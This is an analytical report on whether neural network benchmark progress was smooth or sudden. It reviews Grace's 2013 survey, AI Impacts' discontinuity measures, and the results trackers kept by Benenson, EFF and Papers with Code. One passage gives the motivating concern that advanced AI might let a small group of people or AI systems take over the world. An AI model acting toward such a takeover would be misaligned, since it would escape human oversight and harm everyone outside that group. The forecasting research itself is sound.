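# Reconstructing State-of-the-Art Curves to Test Whether Neural Network Progress Was Smooth or Sudden

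## What is a state-of-the-art curve, and why test whether it is smooth?

A state-of-the-art curve shows the best result anyone had reported on a given test up to each date. It leaves out the many published results that did not set a record. Since about 2013, a few people have used such curves to study whether neural networks, the kind of program behind most of today's artificial intelligence (AI), improved steadily or in jumps. Katja Grace studied the same question for several kinds of software in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI where Grace also worked, then extended it to technology in general in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). The question is hard to answer partly because people use "jump" to mean at least four different things.

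### Benchmarks and records

A benchmark is a fixed dataset with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. For image recognition, the dataset is a large set of photographs that people have labelled with words such as "cat" or "teapot". The organisers split it into a training set and a test set. Developers build and tune their system on the training set, which includes the correct labels. They then run it on the test set, which contains photographs that were not in the training set, and the share it labels wrongly is its error rate. The test needs new photographs because a program can memorise the training labels, and a low error rate on those would show little about how it handles new pictures.

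*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the ImageNet contest, which began in 2010. The organisers released about 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories, kept back the labels of the test images, and had teams send their guesses to a server. Teams learned their scores when the contest closed. Each photograph had one official label even if it showed several things, so a system could submit a short list of guesses and the organisers scored the best match. Top-5 error, the usual figure, is the share of images for which the correct label is not among a system's five guesses. The organisers swapped some categories from year to year, and only 639 of the 1,000 appeared in all five contests up to 2014, so a line through successive winners joins results from slightly different tests.

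A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result on. A training procedure adjusts the weights, example by example, to reduce the network's errors. A convolutional network is a neural network that learns its own image features by applying the same small filters across the whole image. The main alternatives in the early contests were hand-engineered methods, in which people designed the features (such as the directions of the edges in each small patch) and usually put a simple learned classifier on top.

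Now take an invented benchmark of photographs on which five systems have reported results:

| Date | System | Method | Error rate | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | A | hand-engineered | 40% | 40% |
| 2002 | B | hand-engineered | 36% | 36% |
| early 2004 | C | convolutional network | 28% | 28% |
| late 2004 | D | hand-engineered | 35% | 28% |
| 2005 | E | convolutional network | 24% | 24% |

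The state-of-the-art curve plots the lowest error anyone had reached by each date, which is listed in the last column of the table. It starts at 40%, drops to 36% in 2002 and stays there through 2003, when nobody published a result. System C lowers it to 28% and system E to 24%. System D does not affect the curve because C had reached a lower error a few months earlier, so the curve alone doesn't show how well hand-engineered systems performed in 2004. For this reason, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, draw a line through the record-setting results and add a dot for every other result.

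How the curve is drawn also affects how smooth it looks. Joining the records with straight lines makes the toy curve perfectly straight, falling four points a year, while drawing it as steps gives it a flat stretch followed by a drop twice the size of the others.

### Four things that people call a jump

Someone who says that a field jumped may mean any of the following:

- a result landed far ahead of where the earlier trend was heading;
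- one family of methods scored much better than another at the same date;
- the pace of progress changed and stayed changed;
- a result surprised the experts.

These often come together, but each can occur without the others, and the toy table is enough to show it.

System C beats system D, its hand-engineered rival of the same year, by seven points, which is nearly two years of progress at the old pace. Yet C is not ahead of the trend, because the record had been falling by four points a year, and C came two years after B and is eight points lower. In this toy example, hand-engineered systems had almost stopped improving (one point in two years), and the convolutional network supplied the progress that people would otherwise have expected from them. The closest real case is AlexNet, a convolutional network that mislabelled 16.4% of images in the 2012 ImageNet contest, when every other team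 mislabelled 25% or more. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that it was only three to six years ahead of a very short earlier trend.

The example would show a lead over the trend without a gap between methods if C reached 16%, D reached 17%, and E reached 12% the year after. This could happen if C and D both trained on a new and much larger set of pictures. C would then be 20 points below B after two years. At the old rate of four points a year, that drop would have taken five years, so C would be three years ahead of the trend. The two families would be level, and progress would continue at four points a year.

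AI Impacts calls such a lead a discontinuity and measures it in years. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets a reporting threshold of ten years, so the toy lead of three years would go unreported. A discontinuity is "robust" if the researcher also judges it a clear departure from a well-established trend. AI Impacts used the word "discontinuity" more loosely in an earlier page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which applies it to a 2007 chess program that was a bit over five years ahead. The finished investigation lists no discontinuity in the same chess ratings between 1984 and 2018.

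The ship *Great Eastern* is a real example of a lead that did not speed up later progress. Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that it weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, and that apparently nobody built a larger one for forty years.

The pace of progress can change without any single result standing out. If C is back at 28% and the error then falls by six points a year instead of four, it reaches 22% in 2005, 16% in 2006 and 10% in 2007. Each result comes only half a year earlier than the old rate would predict from the one before, but by 2007 the error is 10% instead of 16%. Land speed records are a similar case. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the pace went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year, yet AI Impacts found no record more than ten years ahead of a single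 straight trend. (When it used separate trends for separate periods, it found four, which were 12 to 25 years ahead.) More often, a change of pace and a discontinuity occur together. Grace counted a fairly sharp change of pace in 15 of the project's 38 technological trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She called this a quick observation that needs checking.

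People also confuse a sudden leap with fast progress, but a curve can be steep and still smooth. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* tries to clear up this confusion.

Surprise differs from the others because it depends on what people believed beforehand, which the table does not record. If researchers in 2003 had been sure that convolutional networks could never get below 45% on such pictures, system C would have astonished them, even with the same numbers. Grace's example is a superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance when it is cold enough. In 1986 physicists found one that worked at around 30 degrees above absolute zero, which was about the highest temperature they thought the accepted theory allowed. It was also a kind of ceramic in which they had not expected superconductivity. Grace thinks the discovery was surprising mostly for theoretical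 reasons, though AI Impacts estimates that it was 26 years ahead of the temperature trend and that a related material found the next year was 140 years ahead.

A sudden jump can also be foreseeable. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, put the speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic about 500 years ahead of the earlier trend, but Grace argues that someone watching rocket speeds climb faster than aircraft speeds could plausibly have forecast it. Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of the convolutional network, wrote in an email that Grace reprinted in 2013 that AlexNet's result "stunned" the whole computer vision community. His email is good evidence that researchers were surprised, but taken alone it is poor evidence that progress was sudden.

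A record over all methods can also jump even though every single method improves smoothly. Until 1919 the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they lacked the range to cross, so their progress didn't appear in the transatlantic record. The first plane to cross nonstop went about four times as fast as the fastest liner. A state-of-the-art curve likewise leaves out the progress of any family of methods that is still below the record. In the toy table, there may well have been convolutional networks at 52% in 2001 and 44% in 2002. If so, system C was the next step in a steady series that the curve does not show.

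### Two meanings of "baseline"

Writers tend to use the word "baseline" for what they measure both a gap between methods and a lead over the trend against. In a paper that presents a new system, the baseline is the rival system against which the paper reports its gain, which we call the comparison method. In a study of progress over time, the baseline is the earlier part of the curve, extended forward to give the expected value of a new result, which we call the comparison trend. System C is seven points ahead of its comparison method but zero years ahead of its comparison trend, so saying only that C "far exceeded the baseline" would be true for the method but false for the trend.

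The word has other meanings too. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in another email that Grace reprints, uses it for the score of an almost trivial program, such as one that matches every pronoun to the nearest possible noun and is right 75% or 80% of the time. AI Impacts sometimes uses it for how common leaps have been in the past, which most people would call a base rate.

### Why anyone wanted to know

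Interest in whether progress is smooth came from a worry about advanced AI. Grace began her 2013 survey from the expectation that the smartest minds will one day be software, whose intelligence may then improve as quickly as the underlying algorithms can. If so, past progress in algorithms is a rough guide to that period. She asked, among other things, whether progress tends to be "smooth or lumpy". She thought the size of the jumps could affect how abrupt the transition would be, and whether a small group could get ahead of its competitors and stay there.

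Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, framed the underlying fear as the question of whether advanced AI will let some small group of people or AI systems take over the world. She believed that this could happen without a step change in anything but that it was less likely. If progress is gradual, whoever has the most capable system has rivals with systems nearly as good, who can push back in a way they could not if one system arrived far ahead of the rest. According to the AI Impacts page on the likelihood of a discontinuity before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can match people across most kinds of mental work), a single party gaining a decisive advantage, or a single deployment that settles everything, arguably requires some large discontinuity, so the importance of planning for either depends on how likely a discontinuity is.

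Whether progress is smooth also affects what is worth studying. If a leap is coming, extrapolating present trends won't help much in predicting when human-level AI will arrive, and AI Impacts suggests that research should then turn to how people might prepare or get some warning.

Grace found the debate disappointing, with few people changing their minds, which made outside evidence attractive. The project searched for historical leaps of any kind and, as Discover magazine reported, offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. The plan was to see how often records in other technologies had leapt, use that as a starting expectation for AI, and then adjust it for whatever is particular to AI. Benchmark curves for neural networks inform that adjustment. Repeated leaps in image or speech recognition would make a leap on the way to more general systems less surprising, while a run of steady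 curves would make one more surprising.

So far, only two of the project's 38 trends have concerned AI (chess ratings and ImageNet), and neither contained a discontinuity of ten years or more. Grace said in 2020 that two is not very many. The other 36 are not a fair sample either, because the researchers chose trends that they suspected of containing leaps. They had not seen a convincing argument for expecting a large discontinuity in AI, but they called the question open because many people who had thought about it disagreed.

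### From one benchmark to AI as a whole

A benchmark measures one narrow skill under one scoring rule, and progress in the same field can look steady or sudden depending on which benchmark one picks. Ott and colleagues grouped 1,079 record curves from language and vision benchmarks by shape. Of these, 460 looked most like continuous growth, 378 rose early and levelled off, and 241 stayed nearly flat and then shot up. A flat stretch can mean that methods stopped improving, that researchers lost interest in the benchmark, or that scores reached the highest value the test allows, in which case the curve stays flat however capable the systems become.

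The available measures also don't quite capture what people care about. Grace gives the example of voice recognition, where it is easy to track accuracy in one specific setting but hard to track the range of settings in which the software works well. She expected progress on well-defined measures to overstate the progress that matters, especially where developers use those measures to guide their work.

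It is also unclear how narrow curves combine into broader ones. Jumps on single benchmarks might average out, just as the top speed of all cars presumably rises more smoothly than the top speed of one make. Grace had this intuition in 2020 but doubted it because of cases like the aeroplane, where a smooth narrow trend rose steeply past a broader record and abruptly changed that record's slope.

The last gap is between past research conditions and those of the period the question is about. People did the research behind the early benchmark curves, with the budgets of their day. Grace pointed out in 2013 that once AI reaches human level, machines that are better at research might do much of it, with far more funding, so past rates of improvement would not necessarily be a strong guide.

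## What did the 2013 survey of algorithmic progress find?

According to the abstract of *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, improvements in software "tend to be incremental, forming a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years", a sentence AI Impacts later repeated. Grace wrote the report as a visiting researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI, and MIRI released it on August 2, 2013. Her evidence comes mostly from chess, Go and the factoring of large numbers, and little of it concerns neural networks.

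MIRI's announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, defined algorithmic progress as better performance for a fixed amount of computing hardware. Besides smoothness, Grace wanted to know how fast algorithms improve, whether the gains shrink or grow over time, and how much of the improvement comes at once from a big insight rather than from later tinkering. She described the result as a collection of first glances. Most of her data cover outputs such as speed and accuracy, because inputs (chiefly researchers' time) are harder to measure.

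### The six domains

Chess and Go together count as one domain, so the table has seven rows.

| Domain | Rate of improvement | Part played by hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 5–15% a year | same machines in 2007 and 2009, new ones in 2011 |
| Chess programs | about 50 Elo points a year over four decades | about half, on noisy estimates |
| Go programs | about one stone a year over three decades | about half |
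| Factoring | record grew by 5.5 digits a year over two decades | unclear; computing power rose ten-thousand-fold |
| Physics simulations | no single rate | about half |
| Mixed integer programming | speed roughly doubled each year | none: modern machines throughout |
| Machine learning | steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy | no estimate |

A SAT solver looks for values of the variables that make a logical formula true. Elo points rate players so that the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. In Go, a stone is one unit of the head start given to a weaker player. Mixed integer programming finds the best plan when some of the quantities must be whole numbers.

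Grace estimated the contribution of algorithms by subtracting the progress that faster hardware alone would have produced from the overall progress. She concluded that algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as hardware. Chess and Go are at the top of that range, with algorithms and hardware each contributing about half of the progress.

The SAT figure is lower than her own tables suggest. The time needed to solve industrial problems and hand-made puzzles fell by an average of 19% a year. For randomly generated problems, it fell by 12% a year at the quicker end of each family and 29% at the slower end.

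### How much of this is smooth

In her conclusions, Grace describes progress as fairly consistent on the scale of a few years only for chess, Go and factoring. Some versions of a mixed integer programming solver brought more than five times as much progress as others, and she found the physics data ambiguous. She does not mention machine learning when she discusses consistency there.

In SAT solving, average progress can hide large jumps on individual problems. Grace compared the best times on 189 problems used in two consecutive contests. The ratio of the new time to the old one was spread almost evenly between zero and one, so a problem's solving time was about as likely to fall by 90% as by 10%. A few problems took two to ten times longer.

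Chess is the best case for smooth progress, but Grace found a jump even there. The top program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list gained about 50 points a year, fairly steadily, from 1985 to 2007. Virtually all the progress since 2006 then came at once in 2008, when a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead and the association moved some programs to faster computers. To separate the two effects, Grace checked two other rating lists that had kept their old machines. They jumped at the same time, but by less, and the difference was roughly the 120 points that the average program on the Swedish list had gained. The jump therefore came partly from a better program and partly from faster computers. On one of the other lists, all the top programs lost about 200 points together in 2012. Grace suspected a change in the rating method, since the older programs still existed and the best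 available play can't have got worse.

Progress in Go was also uneven over short periods. In a yearly challenge against strong teenage players, the head start that the best program needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and at another point it stayed the same for three years. Some of this unevenness arose because the organisers recorded progress only in two-stone steps. Over the whole contest, the head start shrank by an average of a little under one stone a year.

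### The machine learning chapter, source by source

The chapter on machine learning has thirteen charts and one list of parsing results. Grace reprinted twelve of the charts from other people's papers and slides, redrew the other from published data, and compiled the list. The chapter has no series for MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) or ImageNet.

| Task | What the chapter contains | Origin |
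|---|---|---|
| Speech transcription | error rates on several kinds of speech | one chart, reprinted from NIST |
| Speech, by amount of training data | error against hours of recordings | two charts, reprinted from Moore |
| Parsing | accuracies from 1989 to 2008 | list compiled by Grace |
| Translation | scores in 2008 and 2009 | one chart, reprinted from NIST |
| Face recognition | missed matches on three datasets | one chart, redrawn from published data |
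| PASCAL VOC | scores on photographs, 2008–2012 | six charts, reprinted from workshop slides |
| Vision, by amount of training data | precision against number of examples | two charts, reprinted from workshop slides |

**Speech.** The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran public tests of speech recognition for years. Its chart plots word error rates, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* page has what is apparently the same chart, or a later version, and describes it as a summary of NIST's tests. The chart combines many tests, and sponsors tended to move on to harder material once the old material became easy.

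Results from different tests therefore can't simply be joined. *The Rich Transcription 2005 Spring Meeting Recognition Evaluation*, by Fiscus, Radde and colleagues, reports that the best system got 30.0% of the words wrong in meetings recorded with distant microphones. *The Rich Transcription 2007 Meeting Recognition Evaluation*, by Fiscus, Ajot and Garofolo, gives 40.6% for conference meetings, with up to four people talking at once. The error rate was about a third higher, far more likely because the recordings or the scoring had become harder than because the technology had got worse.

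According to *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), the government evaluations of telephone speech about a decade earlier also came before deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) became dominant. Most entrants used hidden Markov models, a statistical technique that treats speech as a sequence of unseen states.

The two charts on training data show how error changed with the amount of data, not over time. They come from Moore's *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2003), which took published results for one type of system trained on increasing amounts of broadcast news. When the training recordings grew from 8 hours to 140, the error fell from 26.4% to 21.0%, or about 4.3 points for each tenfold increase in data. At that rate, removing the remaining 21 points would take nearly five more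 tenfold increases, or about 10 million hours. Moore's other data gave totals as low as 600,000 hours, and Grace quotes the full range. Moore estimated that a ten-year-old child has heard about 10,000 hours of speech, an amount that would still leave the machine with an error of 10–20%. The straight-line trend can't continue indefinitely, since error rates would become negative, but it shows how slowly more data alone was reducing error.

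**Parsing** means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Grace's list gives 60–77% accuracy in 1989, 90% in 1992, 92.0% in 2005, 90.6% in 2007 and 93.2% in 2008. A state-of-the-art curve through these numbers would not look smooth, because it would rise at least 13 points in three years and then two points in the next thirteen. But the early figures come from separate papers, and Grace repeats a warning from the textbook she used for the last three figures that even those are not directly comparable. So the list can't establish that there was a jump around 1990.

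NIST's chart compares the teams that took part in both its 2008 and 2009 evaluations of translation from Arabic or Chinese into English. Most scored better in 2009. The chart covers only one year-to-year change, so it can't show whether progress was smooth or sudden.

For face recognition, the redrawn chart shows the share of true matches that a system missed when set to allow one false match per thousand pairs of strangers. This share fell across three government evaluations. Grace adds that effort had most likely grown as well, since US Defense Department funding for biometrics roughly doubled between 2007 and 2011, from $376.8 million to $769.7 million.

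PASCAL VOC was a yearly contest in recognising objects, such as bicycles, in photographs. Its results are the best-controlled material in the chapter, because in some years the organisers also ran the new entries on an older year's pictures. Grace reprints their charts for classification (whether the object is present), detection (where it is), and two side tasks. Progress in detection was slow in 2011, and scores for some objects fell. The comparisons on a fixed set of pictures span at most four contests and stop in 2012, just before convolutional networks changed the contest's results.

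### Neural networks as anecdotes

Neural networks come into the chapter only through remarks. Grace never identifies a system in the charts or in the parsing list as one.

The survey quotes a 2012 paper by Quoc Le and colleagues, who reported 15.8% accuracy at sorting ImageNet pictures into 20,000 categories and called it a leap of 70% over the previous best. That puts the previous best at about 9.3%, so the gain was about 6.5 percentage points. This gain is a lead over a comparison method, and without a trend of earlier results on the same test, nobody can tell how many years of progress it represented.

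Ernest Davis cites neural networks as an exception to his general view. "Startling improvements do sometimes occur," he wrote, and gave an example he had heard about, the success at PASCAL VOC of Geoffrey Hinton, whose team built AlexNet. LeCun's email, which Grace prints a few pages later, places Hinton's victory at the ImageNet contest. Davis probably meant the same event, but Grace does not comment on the difference.

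According to LeCun, Hinton's team won by taking a fairly well-established method, writing a very efficient version for graphics processors, training it on a large dataset in about a week on one machine, and spending eight months trying out tricks. This makes the result harder to use in a study of algorithms, because MIRI's definition holds the hardware fixed and some of the gain LeCun described came from using hardware that suited the method. It is unclear from his email how much.

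### Her rules on selection, applied to her own chapter

Grace knew that the algorithms people write about may improve unusually fast. She advised readers to consider an author's motives and to treat many estimates as optimistic rather than representative. She preferred measurements planned before anyone knew how progress would turn out, so competitions are better evidence than retrospective analyses, and problems chosen early are better than problems chosen after some progress.

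Grace's SAT data include solving times that João Marques-Silva, a researcher in the field, collected on problems chosen to illustrate fast progress. One problem took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a speedup of more than 16,000 times, although it's unclear which computers he used. In the SAT competitions, the gains were 13% a year in one period and 36% in the next. Grace gives her advice to guard against overestimating the speed of progress, but in this example progress also looks far jumpier on the hand-picked problems.

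Most of the machine learning chapter meets her criterion for the type of source, because the NIST tests, the face evaluations and PASCAL VOC were all planned in advance. The parsing list does not, since it is retrospective and its figures come from different tests. Some of the series that meet the criterion are still too short to show their shape, as the translation chart has one interval and the PASCAL VOC charts have at most three.

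Grace's advice on motives applies to both anecdotes, because Le and colleagues were describing their own system and LeCun helped to invent the method he was praising. But LeCun was describing a contest whose organisers kept the test labels hidden, which is the kind of evidence Grace ranks highest. There had been three ImageNet contests by October 2012. A chart of their winners would have been short, but by Grace's rules it would have been a better source than the parsing list.

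Selection also affected which domains the survey covered. A commenter in the online discussion of Grace's report thought the problems were chosen largely because their data were easiest to obtain, "so as to start under the streetlight".

### Citing the survey on neural networks

AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) cites Grace's report for its summary that algorithmic improvements "appear to be relatively incremental". AI Impacts noted that it had not recently examined the topic carefully, that it had not updated the points since 2013, and that machine learning in particular seemed to have progressed faster very recently.

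The survey's summary line can support a claim that chess and Go programs improved fairly steadily over decades. The data didn't include neural network results, though a reader who sees only the summary line will probably assume it covers them. The survey therefore can't show whether neural networks improved steadily or suddenly. The chapter does report two neural leaps, but it gives no curve of earlier results to compare them with.

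The report's comparison of algorithms with hardware has had more influence. The economist Robin Hanson, who saw a draft, asked in the Overcoming Bias post *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* why two such different processes should improve at similar rates. He thought the most plausible explanation was that there are always many decent ideas for better algorithms, and that faster machines let people try more of them. He later added that people may already know of better algorithms that do not work on small machines.

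Something like this seems to have happened with recent neural networks. In *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, MIT FutureTech researchers tested algorithmic innovations and found that most gave small efficiency gains. Most of the past decade's gains in pre-training (the long first stage of training a large model) came from innovations that help more as computing power grows. If that is right, Grace's method of subtracting hardware from total progress would credit algorithms with some gains that depended on hardware.

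### Diminishing returns, and what happened next

The chapter generally portrays progress in machine learning as slowing. Davis wrote in 2012 that the quality of the best vision and language software "tends to plateau out at a level considerably below human abilities". In his email, he wrote that a trivial program usually does fairly well, a moderate amount of work improves on it, and a great deal of work and data adds somewhat more, "and then things get really tough". His example was a 1979 program, written by one graduate student, that extracted facts from newspaper stories with about 40% accuracy. Some 35 years later, the best systems' accuracy was in the mid-60s, though he stressed that the two numbers are not comparable.

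Grace also reports Roger Moore's view, from a 2012 talk, that error rates in conversational speech were approaching an asymptote, or floor, of 20–50%. Her own wording is more careful: she describes past gains as diminishing "in terms of percentage accuracy" and warns that progress that slows by one measure always speeds up by some other.

Speech recognition then improved quickly. The usual test is Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations between strangers. Lim, Roomi and Hall (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, report that the best error rate on it fell from 14% a few years earlier to 8.0%, 6.6%, 5.8% and then their own 5.5%, and credit deep learning for the major improvements. Moore's *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, a timeline on his website, dates the announcement of 8% to May 2015 and a Microsoft scientist's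 claim of parity with humans to August 2017.

Switchboard conversations are fairly easy to transcribe, so Moore's floor may have been wrong by less than these numbers suggest. The Switchboard error rate may already have been near or below 20% when he gave the talk. The range of 20–50% fits the meeting recordings better, where the best systems of 2007 got between 40.6% and 49.8% of the words wrong. The Switchboard test is also narrow. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) points out that it consists of 40 calls between native English speakers.

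Researchers disagreed about the human error rate, so they also disagreed about whether machines had matched people at transcribing speech. According to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025), Microsoft's human transcribers had error rates of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on a harder set of calls, while its system had 5.8% and 11%. A separate experiment put the human error rates at 5.1% and 6.8%, which would make the system worse than people on both. Lim and colleagues did not consider their own 5.5% error rate to be human performance.

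Diminishing returns came back, but at a much lower error rate. *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (2021) reports that by 2021, scores on the two most studied speech benchmarks had surpassed those of human transcribers and largely stopped improving, although people still understood speech better than machines in most settings. Davis correctly predicted a plateau, but on these benchmarks it was not "considerably below human abilities".

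Moore partly expected this in 2003. His paper concluded that more data would not be enough and that the field needed a new approach to change the slope of his trend lines. Grace reprinted the charts without that conclusion. Neural networks look like such an approach, but more data and faster computers arrived in the same years, so the fall in error can't be credited to the method alone. The slowdown that Moore and Davis described was real for the systems of their day, but a forecast that extended it would have missed the progress a different family of methods made within five years.

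## Who collected the best results, and what survives of the collections?

Grace built most of her machine learning chapter from charts that other people had drawn. Other researchers, groups and websites kept trackers, which are running lists of published results. Anyone who now wants a state-of-the-art curve for an early image or speech benchmark has to use those lists or go back to the papers. How much to trust a curve drawn from a tracker depends on who entered the numbers, whether anyone checked them, and what they recorded alongside each score. It also depends on where the numbers came from, because tracker maintainers copied a good deal from one another.

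### Lists that one person kept

Rodrigo Benenson's web page *Who is the best at X?*, better known as "Are we there yet?", lists results in computer vision. He took the idea from a blog by Hao Wooi Lim. Benenson was frustrated that too many papers left the best-performing methods out of their comparisons. Dozens of contributors sent in results, and he checked each entry once but warned that he might have made mistakes.

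The page gives result counts for eleven of its tables, 215 results in total. More than half are for MNIST (50), CIFAR-10 (49) and CIFAR-100 (31), a version of CIFAR-10 with more categories. Benenson pointed readers to MNIST's own page for further results, so his MNIST table was never complete. The ImageNet contest has an entry but no count.

For each result, Benenson recorded the score, the paper, and the conference or journal with its year. He had no field for training data, but he split the PASCAL VOC detection results into two tables, one for systems trained only on the contest's images and one for systems that could train on any data. The page has no last-updated date. It was probably online by August 2015, when Gabriel Synnaeve started a similar list for speech recognition and credited Benenson's page as the inspiration.

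Synnaeve's *WER are we?* (WER stands for word error rate) is a set of tables on the code-sharing site GitHub, where he invited readers to correct them. Each row has the error rate, the paper, the month of publication and a note on the model and its data. The table for LibriSpeech, a benchmark of recorded English speech, begins with a warning that systems may have trained on data beyond LibriSpeech. One row, from June 2021, has an error rate of 1.8% on the easier recordings and a note that the system also learned from a large unlabelled collection. Another row is for human listeners, who got 5.83% of the words wrong. The list last changed in June 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms' *wer_are_we*, an entry in an index of open-source projects.

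In her 2017 essay *Performance Trends in AI*, Sarah Constantin compiled charts and scores for games, images, speech, translation and language, and commented on whether deep learning had beaten the earlier trend in each. Most of her numbers came from existing collections, including MNIST results from LeCun's website, chess ratings from the Swedish association that Grace had also used, and language results from a wiki run by computational linguists. She later corrected how she had read the image results but made no other changes to the essay.

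### The EFF project

In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights organisation, tried to put all such lists in one place. Eckersley and Nasser (2017) published the result, *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, as a notebook, a web page that mixes text, code and charts. They wanted to learn about the likely implications of AI from the data, but began by just gathering it.

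Their design has three levels. A problem is an ability worth having, such as image classification (recognising what is in a picture), and it can contain smaller problems. A metric is a way of measuring progress on a problem, usually a score on a particular dataset, such as the error rate on ImageNet. A measurement is one system's score on one metric at one time, such as AlexNet's 16.4% on October 13, 2012. In this report, a benchmark is a metric together with its dataset, and the measurements are the points used to draw the curve.

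Eckersley and Nasser thought a metric should ideally name both the task a system learns and the kind of training data it learns from. They did this for bAbI, a set of simple reasoning questions in 20 categories, by using separate metrics for 1,000 and 10,000 training examples per category and plotting them as two lines on the same chart. This was sensible because, by their account, researchers had solved the version with 10,000 examples but not the one with 1,000. Each row of their image tables gives the date, algorithm name, score and paper, with nothing about training data and no column for the conference.

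The EFF team typed some of the notebook's numbers in by hand, including part of the vision data. They also wrote scrapers, which are programs that copy data from a web page or document into a structured file. One scraper read Benenson's page, and the team then edited its output by hand. For Atari video games, they pasted in tables from the published papers and ran a program over the text. The finished tables don't show which rows the team edited.

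The notebook also has the log that Benenson's scraper printed while it ran. Under the heading "AWTY, not yet imported" (AWTY is short for "Are we there yet?"), the scraper went through five PASCAL VOC detection tables and printed "Skipping" in front of all 34 rows. Benenson's page has a count for four of these tables, and the number of skipped rows matches each count exactly, so the scraper left out every result in those four. The log doesn't include a reason. All the skipped scores are in mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that rewards finding the objects without raising false alarms. The only other table in that part of the log has plain percentages and wasn't skipped, so I suspect the unit was the cause.

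The gap matters for judging whether progress was smooth. Eleven of the skipped rows come from 2010 and 2011 conferences and journals, before convolutional networks took over, and the EFF tables for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet together have only four rows from before 2012. The skipped tables also include one of the sharpest changes in Benenson's collection, from 29.0 in 2012 to 58.5 and 59.2 in 2014 on PASCAL VOC 2007 with any training data. EFF's archived version contains the same log, so nobody seems to have filled the gap.

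In Eckersley and Nasser's table, 19 of the 20 MNIST rows from before 2012 are dated July 1. Benenson recorded only a year and a venue, so the EFF team apparently used the middle of the year when they had no better date. As a result, three MNIST results from 2003 share one date, and the table doesn't preserve the order in which they appeared.

The ImageNet table lists an error rate of 4.58% from a paper called *Deep Image* between the winners of 2014 and 2015, with only the word "withdrawn" in the algorithm column. Anyone who draws a record curve straight from the table will include this result.

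EFF worked on the project only during 2017. The archived page has a notice that it is there for historical interest and that readers should not treat it as up to date.

### Papers with Code

Papers with Code, a website started in 2018, became the largest tracker. It linked machine learning papers to their code and had a leaderboard for each combination of task, dataset and metric. Its first tables came largely from other people's lists. The site's repository *sota extractor* ("SOTA" is short for state of the art) contains scrapers for the EFF notebook, a hand-annotated collection of language results called NLP-progress, the RedditSota list, and the official pages of three benchmarks. The developers planned to add a program that would extract tasks, datasets and results from papers automatically, and they included a script to evaluate its predictions.

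Users could also add results. Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) calls the site, in effect, the Wikipedia of machine learning research. It grew quickly through imports and user edits. Coursera's *Papers with Code*, citing a blog post by co-creator Robert Stojnic, reports 1,500 leaderboards around the time the site joined Facebook (now Meta) in December 2019. Codesota counts 9,327 when the site ended.

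| Tracker | How results got in | What a row contained | Last activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benenson | contributors; he checked each entry once | score, paper, venue and year | unknown |
| *WER are we?* | Synnaeve, with readers' corrections | error rate, paper, month, notes on model and data | June 2022 |
| Constantin | she collected charts and scores | no common format | 2017 |
| Eckersley and Nasser | typing, scrapers, hand edits | date, algorithm, score, paper | 2017 |
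| Papers with Code | imports, then users' edits | model, paper, date if available, scores, links to code | July 2025 |

Only Synnaeve regularly noted the training data. This is a serious omission in the other collections, because a system trained on ten times as many pictures can set a record without a better method. Readers of those tables have to open the papers to find out whether convolutional networks or larger datasets improved the results.

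The Papers with Code format also has a field for a paper's date but not for the date its row was added. If a user in 2021 entered a forgotten result from 2011, the curve for 2011 changed, and the table alone would not show the change.

### The same numbers in several places

An MNIST result could pass through three collections. A contributor sent it to Benenson, who checked it once. EFF's scraper copied it, someone at EFF perhaps edited it, and the Papers with Code scraper then copied the EFF data. The same error rate in all three therefore comes from one reading of one paper, with two chances for a copying mistake.

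EFF's CIFAR-10 table has 55 rows, five of them from 2017, and Benenson's has 49. For CIFAR-100, EFF's table has 36 rows and Benenson's has 31. EFF therefore probably took most of its results on these two benchmarks from Benenson, and its tables probably also lack whatever results he and his contributors missed.

In *State of the Art in ML*, Thoma began a smaller, hand-kept table of best results in February 2017, with links to both Benenson's and Synnaeve's lists. Thoma and EFF both give an error rate of 0.21% from 2013 for MNIST, but this agreement is little evidence that the number is correct, since both may have taken it from Benenson. For CIFAR-10, Thoma gives an accuracy of 97.28% (an error rate of 2.72%) from a 2017 paper. The best accuracy in a copy of the EFF notebook whose latest rows are from July 2017 is 96.53%, from February 2015. The gap is wider for CIFAR-100, where Thoma has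 84.15% and the EFF copy has 77.29%.

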